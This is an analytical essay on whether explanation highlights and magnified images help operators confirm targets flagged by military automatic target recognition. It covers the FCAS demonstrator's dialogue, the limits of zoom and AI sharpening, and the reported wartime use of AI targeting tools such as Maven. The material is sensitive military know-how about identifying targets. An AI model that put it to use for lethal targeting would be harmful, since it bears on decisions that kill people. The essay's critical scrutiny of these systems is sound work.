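# Explanation highlights and magnified imagery in confirming military targets as hostile

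## What it takes to call a tracked object hostile

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data, such as drone video, and assigns each one a type, such as a kind of vehicle. Armed forces want it because their cameras and radars collect more data than people can review. A human operator may have to confirm or reject the software's label before anyone acts on it. Some designers try to help the operator by adding highlights, which are marks laid over the image to explain the label. One kind, the influence heatmap, colours the regions of the image that most affected the software's result. Another, the part label, names a component the software has detected, such as a radar or a cannon.

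One proposal for such a display comes from the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the European project that is to replace the Eurofighter and similar aircraft from 2040. How much a highlight helps the operator depends on what the operator has to confirm. Classifying a tracked object as hostile means judging that it belongs to the enemy, which takes more than identifying its type correctly.

The FCAS planners' example is the SA-22 "Greyhound", a Russian-designed air-defence weapon mounted on a truck. According to the FCAS Forum's briefing slides, *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), it carries twelve rockets and two double-barrelled 30 mm cannons, and needs four to six seconds to launch after acquiring a target. That short delay gives an aircrew good reason to want it found early.

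### From a patch in the image to a type

Suppose a drone's camera passes over farmland where an SA-22 stands beside a barn. The first step, detection, picks out a patch of the image that differs enough from its surroundings to count as an object. Recognition then places the object in a broad class, here air-defence vehicles, and identification names its type, SA-22. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) treats the three steps together as one likely use of AI in the future aircraft system.

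*Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study of friendly fire for the US Congress, breaks the steps down further into questions, in the order a tank crew might meet them. Is the blob in the thermal sight a vehicle or a large warm rock? Does it have wheels or tracks? Is it a tank or a troop carrier? Was it built in America or abroad? If the tank is foreign, is it an ally's or the enemy's? A crew with a good enough view can answer all the earlier questions from the object's shape, but shape may not show whether a foreign tank belongs to an ally or the enemy.

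The classifier in an ATR system turns an image into a type label and gives a confidence score, a number for how strongly the image supports that label. The FCAS Forum's slides show four detected objects with scores of 83, 70, 65 and 62 per cent. The first score can be read as "right 83 times in 100" only if the developers have compared the scores with the truth on images like the ones the operator will see.

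A track is the system's running record of one object across successive images or sensor readings. It is distinct from the label, and in Osswald and colleagues' system a separate piece of software stabilises the tracks and converts image positions to latitude and longitude. Tracking can fail independently of labelling. If the SA-22 drives behind the barn and a farm lorry comes out the other side, the software may join the two into one track, and the lorry then carries the label that the classifier gave to the SA-22.

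Identifying the type is already hard for the SA-22. According to the FCAS Forum's slides, a tarpaulin may cover the armament, camouflage schemes vary, and many civilian trucks and many of one's own military trucks look similar. A tarpaulin hides the features that distinguish an SA-22 from a lorry.

### Same type, different owner

Even if an object is correctly labeled an SA-22, it may not be hostile. For much of the Cold War, the type of weapon would have shown which side it was on, because NATO forces had NATO weapons and Warsaw Pact forces had Warsaw Pact weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that this no longer held. In the Gulf War, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

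The SA-22 raises a similar problem because the truck carrying it does not reliably identify its owner. A Russian truck under this Russian weapon might suggest that it belongs to Russia or a client, but according to the FCAS Forum's slides, the SA-22 also comes on military trucks of German origin, as in the United Arab Emirates. An observer therefore cannot assume that the vehicle is friendly because the truck is German, or harmless because the truck looks familiar and no launcher is visible.

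The make of truck can still be evidence. If intelligence officers know that the enemy has only one version of the weapon and a neighbouring state has only the other, the chassis shows which of them owns it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes more generally that two air forces may fly the same type of aircraft with different engines, weapons, or radio and radar frequencies. To use such differences, somebody has to know who owns which version, and the classifier has to distinguish the versions. If it labels both "SA-22", that evidence is lost before the operator sees the label.

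A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on ownership. Let *s* be the chance that the type label is right, *a* the share of SA-22s in the area that belong to the enemy, and *b* the share of lookalikes that belong to the enemy. If the picture holds no other clue to the owner, then

P(enemy) = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If we take the slides' 83 per cent at face value for *s*, and invent values of 95 per cent for *a* and 20 per cent for *b*, the probability that the object belongs to the enemy is about 82 per cent. If an ally operates the same weapon nearby, so that only half the SA-22s in the area are the enemy's, the probability drops to about 45 per cent, even though the image, the label and the score are unchanged. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 50 per cent, and a highlight that convinces the operator of the type, even correctly, can't raise it any further.

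When photo interpreters study pictures of the interior of an enemy country, the Office of Technology Assessment notes, they assume that every vehicle parked there is the enemy's and concentrate on what it is. In combat identification, it may be easy to tell whether a vehicle is a truck or a tank but very hard to tell whose it is, so methods and habits of mind from photo interpretation do not carry over safely.

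### What evidence of allegiance looks like

Most of the evidence about who owns an object comes from outside its picture, and some of that evidence is the object's location and movement. *Who Goes There* gives the example of long-range surveillance, which can sometimes follow an aeroplane from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield. An unknown unit approaching from enemy-held ground is also more suspect at first than one coming from the rear. Such inferences fail when somebody is lost. In the Gulf War, American troops mistook some of their own armoured personnel carriers for the enemy because the vehicles were cutting across the general direction of the advance. Air crews also treat aircraft flying in formation with a known hostile as hostile, a rule they informally call "guilt by association". The rule is usually right, but it fails when a friendly fighter is chasing an enemy.

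In question-and-answer systems, a friendly vehicle carries a transponder that replies to a coded radio query. A valid reply is good evidence that the vehicle is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence of anything, since the object may be neutral or a friend with a broken transponder. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore suggests using queries to sort objects into friends and unknowns, and other sensors to find the enemies among the unknowns. A civilian lorry would at first be classed as unknown, along with the SA-22, because it has no reason to carry a military transponder.

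Military displays show an object's type and its allegiance separately. In the US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the icon in the middle of a map symbol shows what the object is, while the shape and usually the colour of the frame around it show its "standard identity". Any frame can go round any icon, and the standard includes, for example, a symbol for a hostile civilian automobile. The standard has six identities, plus a category for tracks that nobody has yet assessed.

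| Identity | What it means for a track |
|---|---|
| Pending | It has not yet gone through identification |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it without identifying it |
| Friend | It belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend |
| Neutral | The signs are that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
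| Suspect | It is potentially hostile |
| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

The official definition of hostile is based on the threat an object poses, while ordinary usage is based on whether it belongs to the enemy. An enemy air-defence vehicle is usually hostile in both senses. Under the official definition, the designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". Permission to fire depends on the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when, against what and how it may use force, and on legal duties to verify a target.

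Given that list, a choice between only "confirm" and "reject" is ambiguous. An operator who confirms a box labelled "SA22 (83%)" may mean that the object is an SA-22, or that it is an enemy SA-22. An operator who rejects it may accept the type but doubt that it belongs to the enemy. If the system stores both judgements as one click, nobody can later tell which was wrong.

The judgement also depends on where the burden of proof lies. Defenders of an aircraft carrier treat an approaching unknown as hostile until shown otherwise, because one attacker getting through could be disastrous. Fighter crews covering a wide area, with more defences behind them, assume that an unknown may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile. Two operators with the same evidence about a track can therefore reach different answers, each correct under their orders.

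Misidentification is only one cause of mistaken attacks. The US Army attributed 26 per cent of 58 direct-fire friendly-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to misidentified targets, and 45 per cent to poor coordination. These figures are old and cover only friendly troops, not civilians, but they suggest that a better picture of the target would not have prevented many of the incidents. Crews also sometimes reject correct information. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

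### Where the human stands, and where such systems are in use

Osswald and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person makes the decisions and acts. With a human on the loop, the system decides and acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene. An operator who must confirm each classification is in the loop, regardless of how long they look or how much evidence is on the screen.

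That gap matters because AI-supported targeting is already in wartime use. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The system now combines satellite imagery, other sensor data and intelligence reports, and supports planning as well as recognition. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

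The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Unnamed sources told the *Washington Post* that while planners prepared the strikes, Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, as relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). The *Post* also credited AI in part for the 1,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, publicly confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", but how much of the target identification the software did is much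 less clear.

Other armies have comparable tools. Kahn and colleagues list Gospel and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which Ukraine uses to pool battlefield sensor data. Much of this work differs from identifying a vehicle in a video frame, so evidence about one does not fully apply to the other. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) lists serious concerns that still need attention, including how accurately such systems identify legitimate targets.

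There is little public evidence on results, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early Maven use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports cite American officials who confirm US involvement, and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

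It is not public whether the people approving strikes during the war saw a confidence score, a magnified image or any kind of highlight, or how long they had for each target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. A Pentagon official has demonstrated online how the system turns an observed threat into a list of options for a commander, and press photographs show staff at its interface. Newsmax cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the third week, but outsiders can't calculate the time per decision without knowing the number of reviewers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small". By contrast, the developers of the FCAS demonstrator, a simulation that has never directed a weapon, have published what their operator sees.

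## The confirmation dialogue proposed for the Future Combat Air System

The demonstrator came out of the FCAS Forum, a working group that Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up in 2019 to discuss the responsible use of technology in the new aircraft system. The participants listed in the forum's *Topics & Protocols* include engineers, air force officers, lawyers, theologians and a novelist. In April 2021 the group decided to build a simulation in which people could try out an AI-assisted search for targets, according to the chronology in Koch and Grohs's *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (2023). Airbus hired FKIE and a company called Data Machine Intelligence Solutions to develop it.

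*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) gives the fullest description of what the operator should be able to do. Wolfgang Koch is FKIE's chief scientist.

### What the operator can ask

In Koch's scenario, an uncrewed aircraft called a remote carrier flies ahead of the crewed jets to find enemy air defences. It carries cameras, as well as signals intelligence sensors that pick up radio and radar emissions. The ATR software marks the vehicles it recognises on the operator's screen and labels each with a type and a level of certainty. The operator has to identify every relevant object and can choose to open a confirmation dialogue for any of them.

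Suppose the software has marked the SA-22 beside the barn. The operator can first request a magnified image that highlights the elements the system recognised, perhaps the radar and a cannon. The operator can then ask which sensor, if any, "tipped the scales" towards classifying the object as hostile, and how confident the system is in each kind of sensor. For example, the camera may have shown little more than a lorry with a bulky load, while the signals sensor detected an air-defence radar transmitting from the same spot. Finally, software checks the object against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms can do that, and the operator confirms the result.

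Koch proposes this dialogue so that soldiers will weigh a recommendation themselves instead of confirming it merely because they trust the system that made it. A deep-learning classifier gives them little to weigh, because its users cannot see how it reaches a result. He lists several ways the picture on the screen can be wrong. Sensors malfunction, programmers make mistakes, and developers misuse training data. Algorithms can produce objects that do not exist and miss real ones. An enemy may take over a sensor and feed false data into the network. In any of these cases, the label and score might look normal to the operator.

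His colleague Bert van Heukelom, who runs Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, described the purpose differently. He said that the display should make the AI's recommendations "well understood and accepted", as quoted in Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. Acceptance is a different goal from scrutiny. A display could achieve it by leading operators to accept nearly every label, including the wrong ones that worry Koch.

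Koch expects the dialogue to give a "more unambiguous identification" of an object as hostile, though he qualifies this with "ostensibly" and offers no test of it. A magnified image mostly helps to identify a vehicle's type, not its owner. According to the minutes of the FCAS Forum's October meeting the year before, someone asked how the system would discriminate between civilian and military targets, and was told that the AI helped only with classification and that discrimination was harder (FCAS Forum, 2021). At a later meeting, participants noted that such a system needs basic data on which nation has which weapons (FCAS Forum, *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol*, 2022). Koch's dialogue could use these data, since he wants it to bring in additional sources, but he does not describe a step in which the operator asks who owns the vehicle.

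### From mock-up to working software

The designers' first sketch, in the FCAS Forum's German slides from April 2021, was blunter than Koch's text. One panel reads "SA22 (87%)" and has the part labels "Radar" and "Rockets". Another reads "SA22 (83%)", with "Radar" and "Cannon". Both have a field for the rules of engagement above the buttons "Engage", "Ignore" and "Review". An operator would therefore have confirmed the label and approved an attack with the same click.

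By October the designers had changed the dialogue. The panel in the FCAS Forum's slides for that meeting still reads "SA22 (83%)", with the labels "Radar" and "Cannon", but the operator can now confirm, reject, review or investigate. The panel also has a new field for signals intelligence beside the one for the rules. Without "Engage", agreeing with a classification no longer looks like an order to fire, but "Confirm" still does not separate what the object is from who owns it.

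Some participants at the October meeting were uneasy about the percentage. One of them asked why the AI had identified the object as an SA-22 and whether the system would include an explanation. The developers answered that Airbus already had the recognition software, but that they were showing a mock-up of the explanations to come, so the two part labels only illustrated what they hoped for. Participants also disagreed about what an operator should do with a number like 83. The legal argument was that rules of engagement will never specify a percentage at which to confirm a target, and that the person acting has to be sure. The reply from the operator's side was that people decide on probabilities anyway, in fog or under stress, with or without AI. Another participant warned that some observers consider 80 per cent high and others consider it low.

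Koch and Grohs list a first version of the simulator for October 2022 and a second for March 2023. Osswald and colleagues described the working software in July 2023. It shows synthetic 4K video from the environment that Airbus uses to train pilots. The operator watches military vehicles among civilian buildings and roads, and the software marks the vehicles it classifies as air-defence systems. Three buttons below the video let the operator confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation.

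Airbus's own recognition software uses a neural network to extract features from the image. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between classes, then uses those features to detect and classify objects. Airbus supplied this model as a black box, so the other developers could give it images and read its results but could not inspect its workings. They therefore chose LIME, an explanation method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME uses many altered copies of an image to estimate which regions affected the result, and the operator sees its output as a heatmap to the right of the video.

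| | Mock-up, October 2021 | Koch's text, 2022 | Working version, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Part labels "Radar" and "Cannon" | Recognised elements, in a magnified image | Heatmap of influential regions |
| Other sensors | A signals intelligence field | Which sensor decided, with confidence for each kind | None described |
| Rules of engagement | A field | A software check, which the operator confirms | None described |
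| Operator's choices | Confirm, reject, review, investigate | Confirm the target; confirm compliance with the rules | Confirm, reject, mark for investigation |

Two of Koch's three functions are missing from the description of the working version. That version used a single video feed, so nobody could have asked which sensor decided the result.

### Named parts and coloured regions

The highlight also changed, which is easy to overlook because both kinds mark the same vehicle. The operator can check whether there is a cannon where the part label "Cannon" appears, and someone who knows the SA-22 can also tell whether it is the right size and in the right place. If the label is on a roll of tarpaulin, the operator has found an error.

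A heatmap does not name the parts it highlights. If it colours the back of the truck, the classifier's result depended on something there, which might be the cannon, the outline of the load or the shadow beneath it. The operator has to work out which, and an operator who has just read "SA22" is likely to assume it was the cannon. Osswald and colleagues describe the heatmap as showing the features of the target that were "essential for the detection", but a region can influence the result without containing any part that a soldier would recognise.

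A part label can be accurate without explaining the classification. One piece of software could correctly find the cannon while the classifier that produced "SA22" relied on the wheels. The designers had seen a related problem early on. In a slide from April 2021, the FCAS Forum asked why anyone needs explainable AI when deep learning is almost perfect, and responded by asking whether the most significant features actually cause the result. A heatmap can correctly show what the classifier relied on, but the operator may still have to guess what it means.

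Koch's phrase "recognized elements of the tracked object" fits the part labels better than the heatmap. To get from the heatmap to part labels, the developers would have needed either a classifier that detects parts before identifying the type, or separate software to name whatever lies in the coloured regions. Airbus could not have used the first option without changing the black-box model. The second would add another source of error, because the naming software could also be wrong.

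### An easy case for ownership

The demonstrator's scenario is set around Affoltern am Albis, a Swiss town near Zurich, where the mission is to destroy a hostile power relay station. Two SA-22 batteries already guard the station, and two more move in during the video. The designers added military convoys to distract the operator. One convoy passes on the motorway just as the fourth battery arrives from the south. The operator has to assess as many tracks as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down. The developers discussed the example with the German Air Force, which agreed that finding these targets without AI would be hopeless.

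All four SA-22 batteries in this scenario belong to the enemy, and no ally or neutral state operates the weapon nearby. Correctly identifying a vehicle as an SA-22 is therefore enough to establish that it is the enemy's. The simulation can make people think about tarpaulins, camouflage and lookalike lorries, but it cannot show whether the dialogue would stop someone from confirming an ally's SA-22 as hostile.

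### No published results and no joint fighter

The software records users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report none, and no results seem to have appeared since. Koch had wanted users to do the task both with and without AI support. That comparison would not isolate the effect of the heatmap, because users with AI support would see both the labels and the heatmap. Separating their effects would require another group that saw the labels without the heatmap.

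The forum had asked for this kind of evidence. According to the October 2021 minutes, operators would have to judge whether the tool lowered the error rate or created new errors. In March 2023 Koch and Grohs presented a proposed extension, the Aerial Combat Cloud User Experience Demonstrator, along with a prototyping laboratory for feedback from the German Air Force. Any feedback the air force gave is not public. As of May 2026, the newest minutes on the forum's home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, were those of March 2023.

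*Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported on 8 June 2026 that the two countries no longer planned to build the aircraft together. Dassault, the French manufacturer, and Airbus had quarrelled over control of the design and ownership of the intellectual property. France, unlike Germany, also needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons. In July President Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and engine had stopped, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. Cooperation is to continue on other elements, including the combat cloud, the network meant to link aircraft and drones.

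The confirmation dialogue belongs with the drones and the network more than with the fighter, since its operator works the sensors of a remote carrier. Airbus led both, so the idea could continue without the fighter. But Sprenger (2026) reported in June, in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, that the existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026 and that German and Spanish companies have asked for continued funding.

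AviationPros' *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026) reports that Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, expects a decision by the end of March 2027 on whether to join the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan or back a project that Airbus would develop with other European partners. France is going ahead alone, with a demonstrator phase from 2027 and development of the operational aircraft from 2029, according to Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale's successor*. There is no public sign that any of these projects has taken over the Ethical AI Demonstrator.

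### Does the operator need the explanation?

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) doubts that explanations are much use to the people who deploy a weapon, though he accepts that they help engineers train a system and find out why it went wrong. An engineer who discovers that a classifier reacts to bare ground under the vehicle can collect better images and retrain it, but an operator with a drone over enemy territory has very little time to decide about one object.

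Wood thinks explanations could do harm in that setting. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who showed two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog. They looked similar, though one marked the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute. A soldier who has watched a system perform well, and has come to read its heatmaps as justifications, may not notice when one supports an absurd classification. He thinks richer explanations don't solve this, because those short enough to read in combat leave out factors that mattered, while complete ones take too long to read and require a computer scientist's training.

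Wood also worries that commanders may assume that anyone who can read the explanations can run the system, or that someone trained on one system can switch to another. Explainability then becomes a "check box" that permits deployment. Wood would prefer handlers, people who have trained with one system for a long time and know how it behaves, as a dog handler knows a dog. His dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six distinguishable ways, and faster, more frantic sniffing means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before Wood stops him. Wood could tell a stranger this, but the stranger would have to ask "faster and more frantic than what?" Likewise, an operator who has worked with one classifier for months may know that it tends to mistake covered lorries for launchers in low sun, which a single heatmap would not show.

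The best reply starts from Wood's own concession that training cannot include every scenario, or every scenario from every angle and in all weathers. A system in the field will therefore meet things that are new to it. For example, a tarpaulin-covered SA-22 might be on a make of truck that was absent from the training images, or a new civilian lorry might resemble a covered SA-22. The engineers who could make best use of an explanation are not there, and somebody may have fired by the time they analyse the case. Only the operator can question the label beforehand. A handler's experience also helps least in these cases, because it comes from watching the system deal with familiar objects.

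This shows that the operator needs some way to question the label. Whether a highlight provides one depends on whether it tends to look different when the label is wrong. If we again take the score of 83 per cent at face value, the odds that the label is right are 83 to 17, or about 4.9 to 1. Let *H* stand for what the operator sees in the highlight. Then

odds after seeing *H* = 4.9 × P(*H* if the label is right) ÷ P(*H* if the label is wrong)

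If the heatmap colours the load bed for nine in ten SA-22s and for nine in ten lorries misclassified as SA-22s, seeing a coloured load bed does not change the odds that the label is right, however convincing it looks. If a highlight instead picks out a recognisable cannon in 60 per cent of correct cases and 20 per cent of wrong ones, seeing it triples those odds to about 15 to 1, raising the probability that the label is right from 83 to 94 per cent. These figures are invented, but developers could measure the real ones by testing the classifier on vehicles of known type.

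They could do so only for the kinds of vehicle they thought to include. For an object unlike any of those, nobody knows how often a reassuring highlight accompanies a wrong label. Such objects are what make the operator indispensable, but they are also where the highlight is hardest to interpret. Wood accepts that explanations may add something to a well-trained team, and a handler who knows how the heatmaps usually look might notice a strange one. Otherwise the operator has to judge the vehicle from the picture.

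## What a magnified image adds

In Koch's dialogue, an operator can first request a magnified image. Koch does not specify how the system would produce it, although this determines whether the operator gets any new evidence. The system could zoom in with the camera's lens, enlarge the pixels it has already recorded, or use an AI model to sharpen them, and the results may look much alike on the screen.

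### Optical and digital zoom

A camera's sensor is a grid of detectors, each of which measures the light from a small patch of the scene. Optical zoom adjusts the lens so that the vehicle's image covers more detectors. Each detector then measures a smaller patch, so the camera records details it missed before. Digital zoom spreads the existing measurements over more of the screen. Ordinary methods fill the gaps by copying or blending neighbouring pixels. Resch explains in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that these methods calculate every new value from the original ones with a known formula.

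Suppose the drone films the SA-22 beside the barn side-on, and the truck with its covered load is 3 metres high. If each pixel covers 0.25 metres, the truck is 12 pixels high. Engineers often measure detail in line pairs, meaning one dark stripe next to one light stripe. Each stripe needs at least one pixel, so 12 pixels can show at most 6 line pairs. Fourfold digital zoom displays the truck 48 pixels high, but these are all calculated from the original 12, so the image contains no more detail. With fourfold optical zoom, each pixel covers about 6 centimetres, so the camera records the truck at 48 pixels high and can show up to 24 line pairs.

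Digital zoom would not let an operator check the part label "Cannon". The barrel of a 30 mm cannon is much narrower than 25 centimetres, so in the original image it might darken a row of pixels slightly but would have no visible shape. Zooming in would only enlarge those pixels.

Digital zoom can still help, because a person may be unable to make out a 12-pixel truck on a large or dim display. Military pilots often keep their displays dim at night so they can also see outside, as Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) note in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*. Enlarging the image lets the operator see everything the camera recorded, but enlarging it beyond that point adds nothing.

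Optical zoom has limits too. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs show images of a tank from increasing distances, each magnified so that the tank looks the same size. At the longest range, the tank is hard to identify because diffraction in the lens has blurred the image. A stronger zoom also narrows the field of view and may need better stabilisation, according to Lombardo's *Target Acquisition Paper*.

Digital zoom can show the operator the same pixels that the classifier used, which helps the operator check the classification. Optical zoom produces a new image after the classification. This image may be much better evidence about the vehicle, but the classifier has not yet processed it and might give it a different label.

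### How much detail people need

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, published a rule for how much detail people need to recognise a military object. He expressed this as the number of line pairs that had to fit across the object, or over the height of a vehicle, for observers to succeed half the time. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists his values and those of ACQUIRE, a 1990 model that updated them for newer thermal cameras.

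| Task | What the observer can tell | Johnson (line pairs) | ACQUIRE (line pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 | not listed |
| Classification | Its broad class | not listed | 1.5 |
| Recognition | Its kind, such as a jeep or a tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Identification | Its exact type | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 6.0 |

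The two sets of values are not interchangeable, because ACQUIRE measures the target in two dimensions and Johnson used one. Both are also easy to misread as the resolution at which people reliably succeed, when they mark the point at which people fail half the time. A formula that Johnson and a colleague published in 1974 gives the chance of success at other resolutions. If *N* is the number of line pairs across the target, *N*₅₀ the number needed for an even chance, and *r* = *N* ÷ *N*₅₀, then

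P(success) = *r*^*E* ÷ (1 + *r*^*E*), where *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*r*

With Johnson's values, the truck's 6 line pairs give an 82 per cent chance of recognising the kind of vehicle, but only a 45 per cent chance of identifying the exact type. Fourfold digital zoom leaves the chance of identification at 45 per cent, while fourfold optical zoom would raise it above 99 per cent if the lens kept the image sharp. The 45 per cent is very rough because Johnson's value for identification has a margin of 1.5 line pairs, so the chance could be anywhere from 29 to 67 per cent.

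Real scenes add more uncertainty. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which the number of line pairs needed for detection rose from 0.5 in uncluttered scenes to 2.5 in cluttered ones. In a 1969 test of recognising letters and other symbols, individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. The part of the object that the detail shows also matters. A 1970 study found that observers had to see the engine intakes and the position of the fuselage to identify an F-100 fighter. Six line pairs across a tarpaulin may therefore be less useful for identifying an SA-22 than two across an exposed launcher.

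Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, who worked for the US Army, called predictions from the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed". The criteria depend only on the finest pattern an observer can see, and ignore how strongly coarser details stand out. Counting pixels, as in the example above, is cruder still, since the truck would cover 12 pixels even in thick haze. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs replaced the criteria with the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, which accounts for contrast at every scale of detail, as well as noise, blur and the limits of the human eye.

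The Army had adopted the TTP metric in its models by 2007, according to *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (2007). *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* reports that one Johnson cycle, or line pair, corresponds to 2.7 TTP cycles for recognition and identification, so Johnson's 6.4 cycles become about 17 TTP cycles. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that models of this kind still rarely include differences between observers.

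### Detail that the camera never measured

AI sharpening, or super-resolution, turns a small, blurred image into a large, crisp one, but it doesn't remove these limits, because many different scenes could have produced the same 12 pixels. As *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains, older models in effect average the possibilities, which leaves the image blurred. Generative models pick one possibility and draw it sharply, so the viewer no longer sees the blur that showed the details were uncertain.

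A dark streak on the SA-22's load could be a cannon barrel, a pipe or a fold in the tarpaulin. A generative model renders it as one of these based partly on what it learned from other images. If its training images included many air-defence vehicles, it might draw a barrel. The operator would then see a convincing cannon that came from photographs of other trucks. *Hallucination Score* describes a model that added feathers to a stone, and warns that such models can change text and faces. It singles out digital zoom on cameras as a use for which current generative models are not trustworthy enough.

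Running the same model repeatedly can expose this kind of guessing. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) had ChatGPT remove the mask from one photograph of a US senator 100 times, then used face-recognition software to compare each result with the senator's real face. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the results ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, while pairs of real photographs of the same person averaged 0.71. Filling in hidden parts of a face is harder than sharpening visible ones, but in both cases the model has to invent what the camera did not record.

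People do act on invented detail. In January 2026, an AI-enhanced still from blurry video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis circulated online. Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-Enhanced Image of ICE Encounter with Alex Pretti* (2026) reports that some viewers thought the still showed a gun in his hand. The original videos, viewed frame by frame, showed that an agent had already disarmed him.

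Sharpening can draw on real evidence if it combines several frames. As the drone moves, each frame samples the truck at slightly different points, so together the frames hold more measurements than any one of them. Sharpening a single image relies instead on patterns learned from other images, as *Beyond Pretty Pictures* (2025) notes in its work on satellite photographs. But to combine frames, the software has to align them correctly, which is harder when a vehicle turns or its gun moves.

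Sharpening also does not necessarily help the classifier. *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection* (2026) tested fourfold sharpening and found that better image-quality scores did not automatically lead to better object detection. If the system shows the operator a sharpened image while the classifier works from the original, a highlight may fall on a detail that was not in the classifier's input.

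### What a crop leaves out

Magnifying one object removes most of its surroundings from view. The FCAS demonstrator's video is 4K, so each frame is 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. At 0.25 metres per pixel, a frame shot from directly above covers 960 by 540 metres of ground. Fourfold zoom reduces this to 240 by 135 metres, a sixteenth of the area. A tight crop around the truck would show only a few metres on each side.

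The area cropped out by magnifying the image may contain the best evidence of who owns the truck, such as the other vehicles in its convoy or the road it came from. It may also contain people. In the wide view, a person half a metre across covers two pixels, or one line pair, which by Johnson's rule gives observers an even chance of detecting them. The operator could easily miss them there, and could not see them at all in a tight crop of the truck.

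A still crop also removes movement. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, modellers have traditionally assumed that observers need only two-thirds as many line pairs for a moving target as for a stationary one. If that holds for identification, Johnson's 6.4 line pairs fall to about 4.3. The truck's 6 line pairs would then be enough for a better-than-even chance of identifying it while it was driving, but not in a still crop. A short magnified clip would keep some of the benefit of movement. Showing the crop beside the wide view would keep the surroundings available, though an operator studying the crop is not watching the rest of the screen.

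### When the track has jumped

All of this assumes that the magnified image shows the object the classifier labelled, which may not be true if the track has jumped to another object. Suppose that, behind the barn, the track has moved from the SA-22 to the farm lorry and kept the label "SA22 (83%)". When the operator asks for a magnified image, the system crops the latest frame at the track's current position and shows the lorry.

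A careful operator may notice that the lorry has no launcher and reject the label. The lorry is then safe, but the real SA-22 behind the barn is still unlabelled. If a tarpaulin covers the lorry's load, the operator may instead assume the launcher is underneath and confirm the label.

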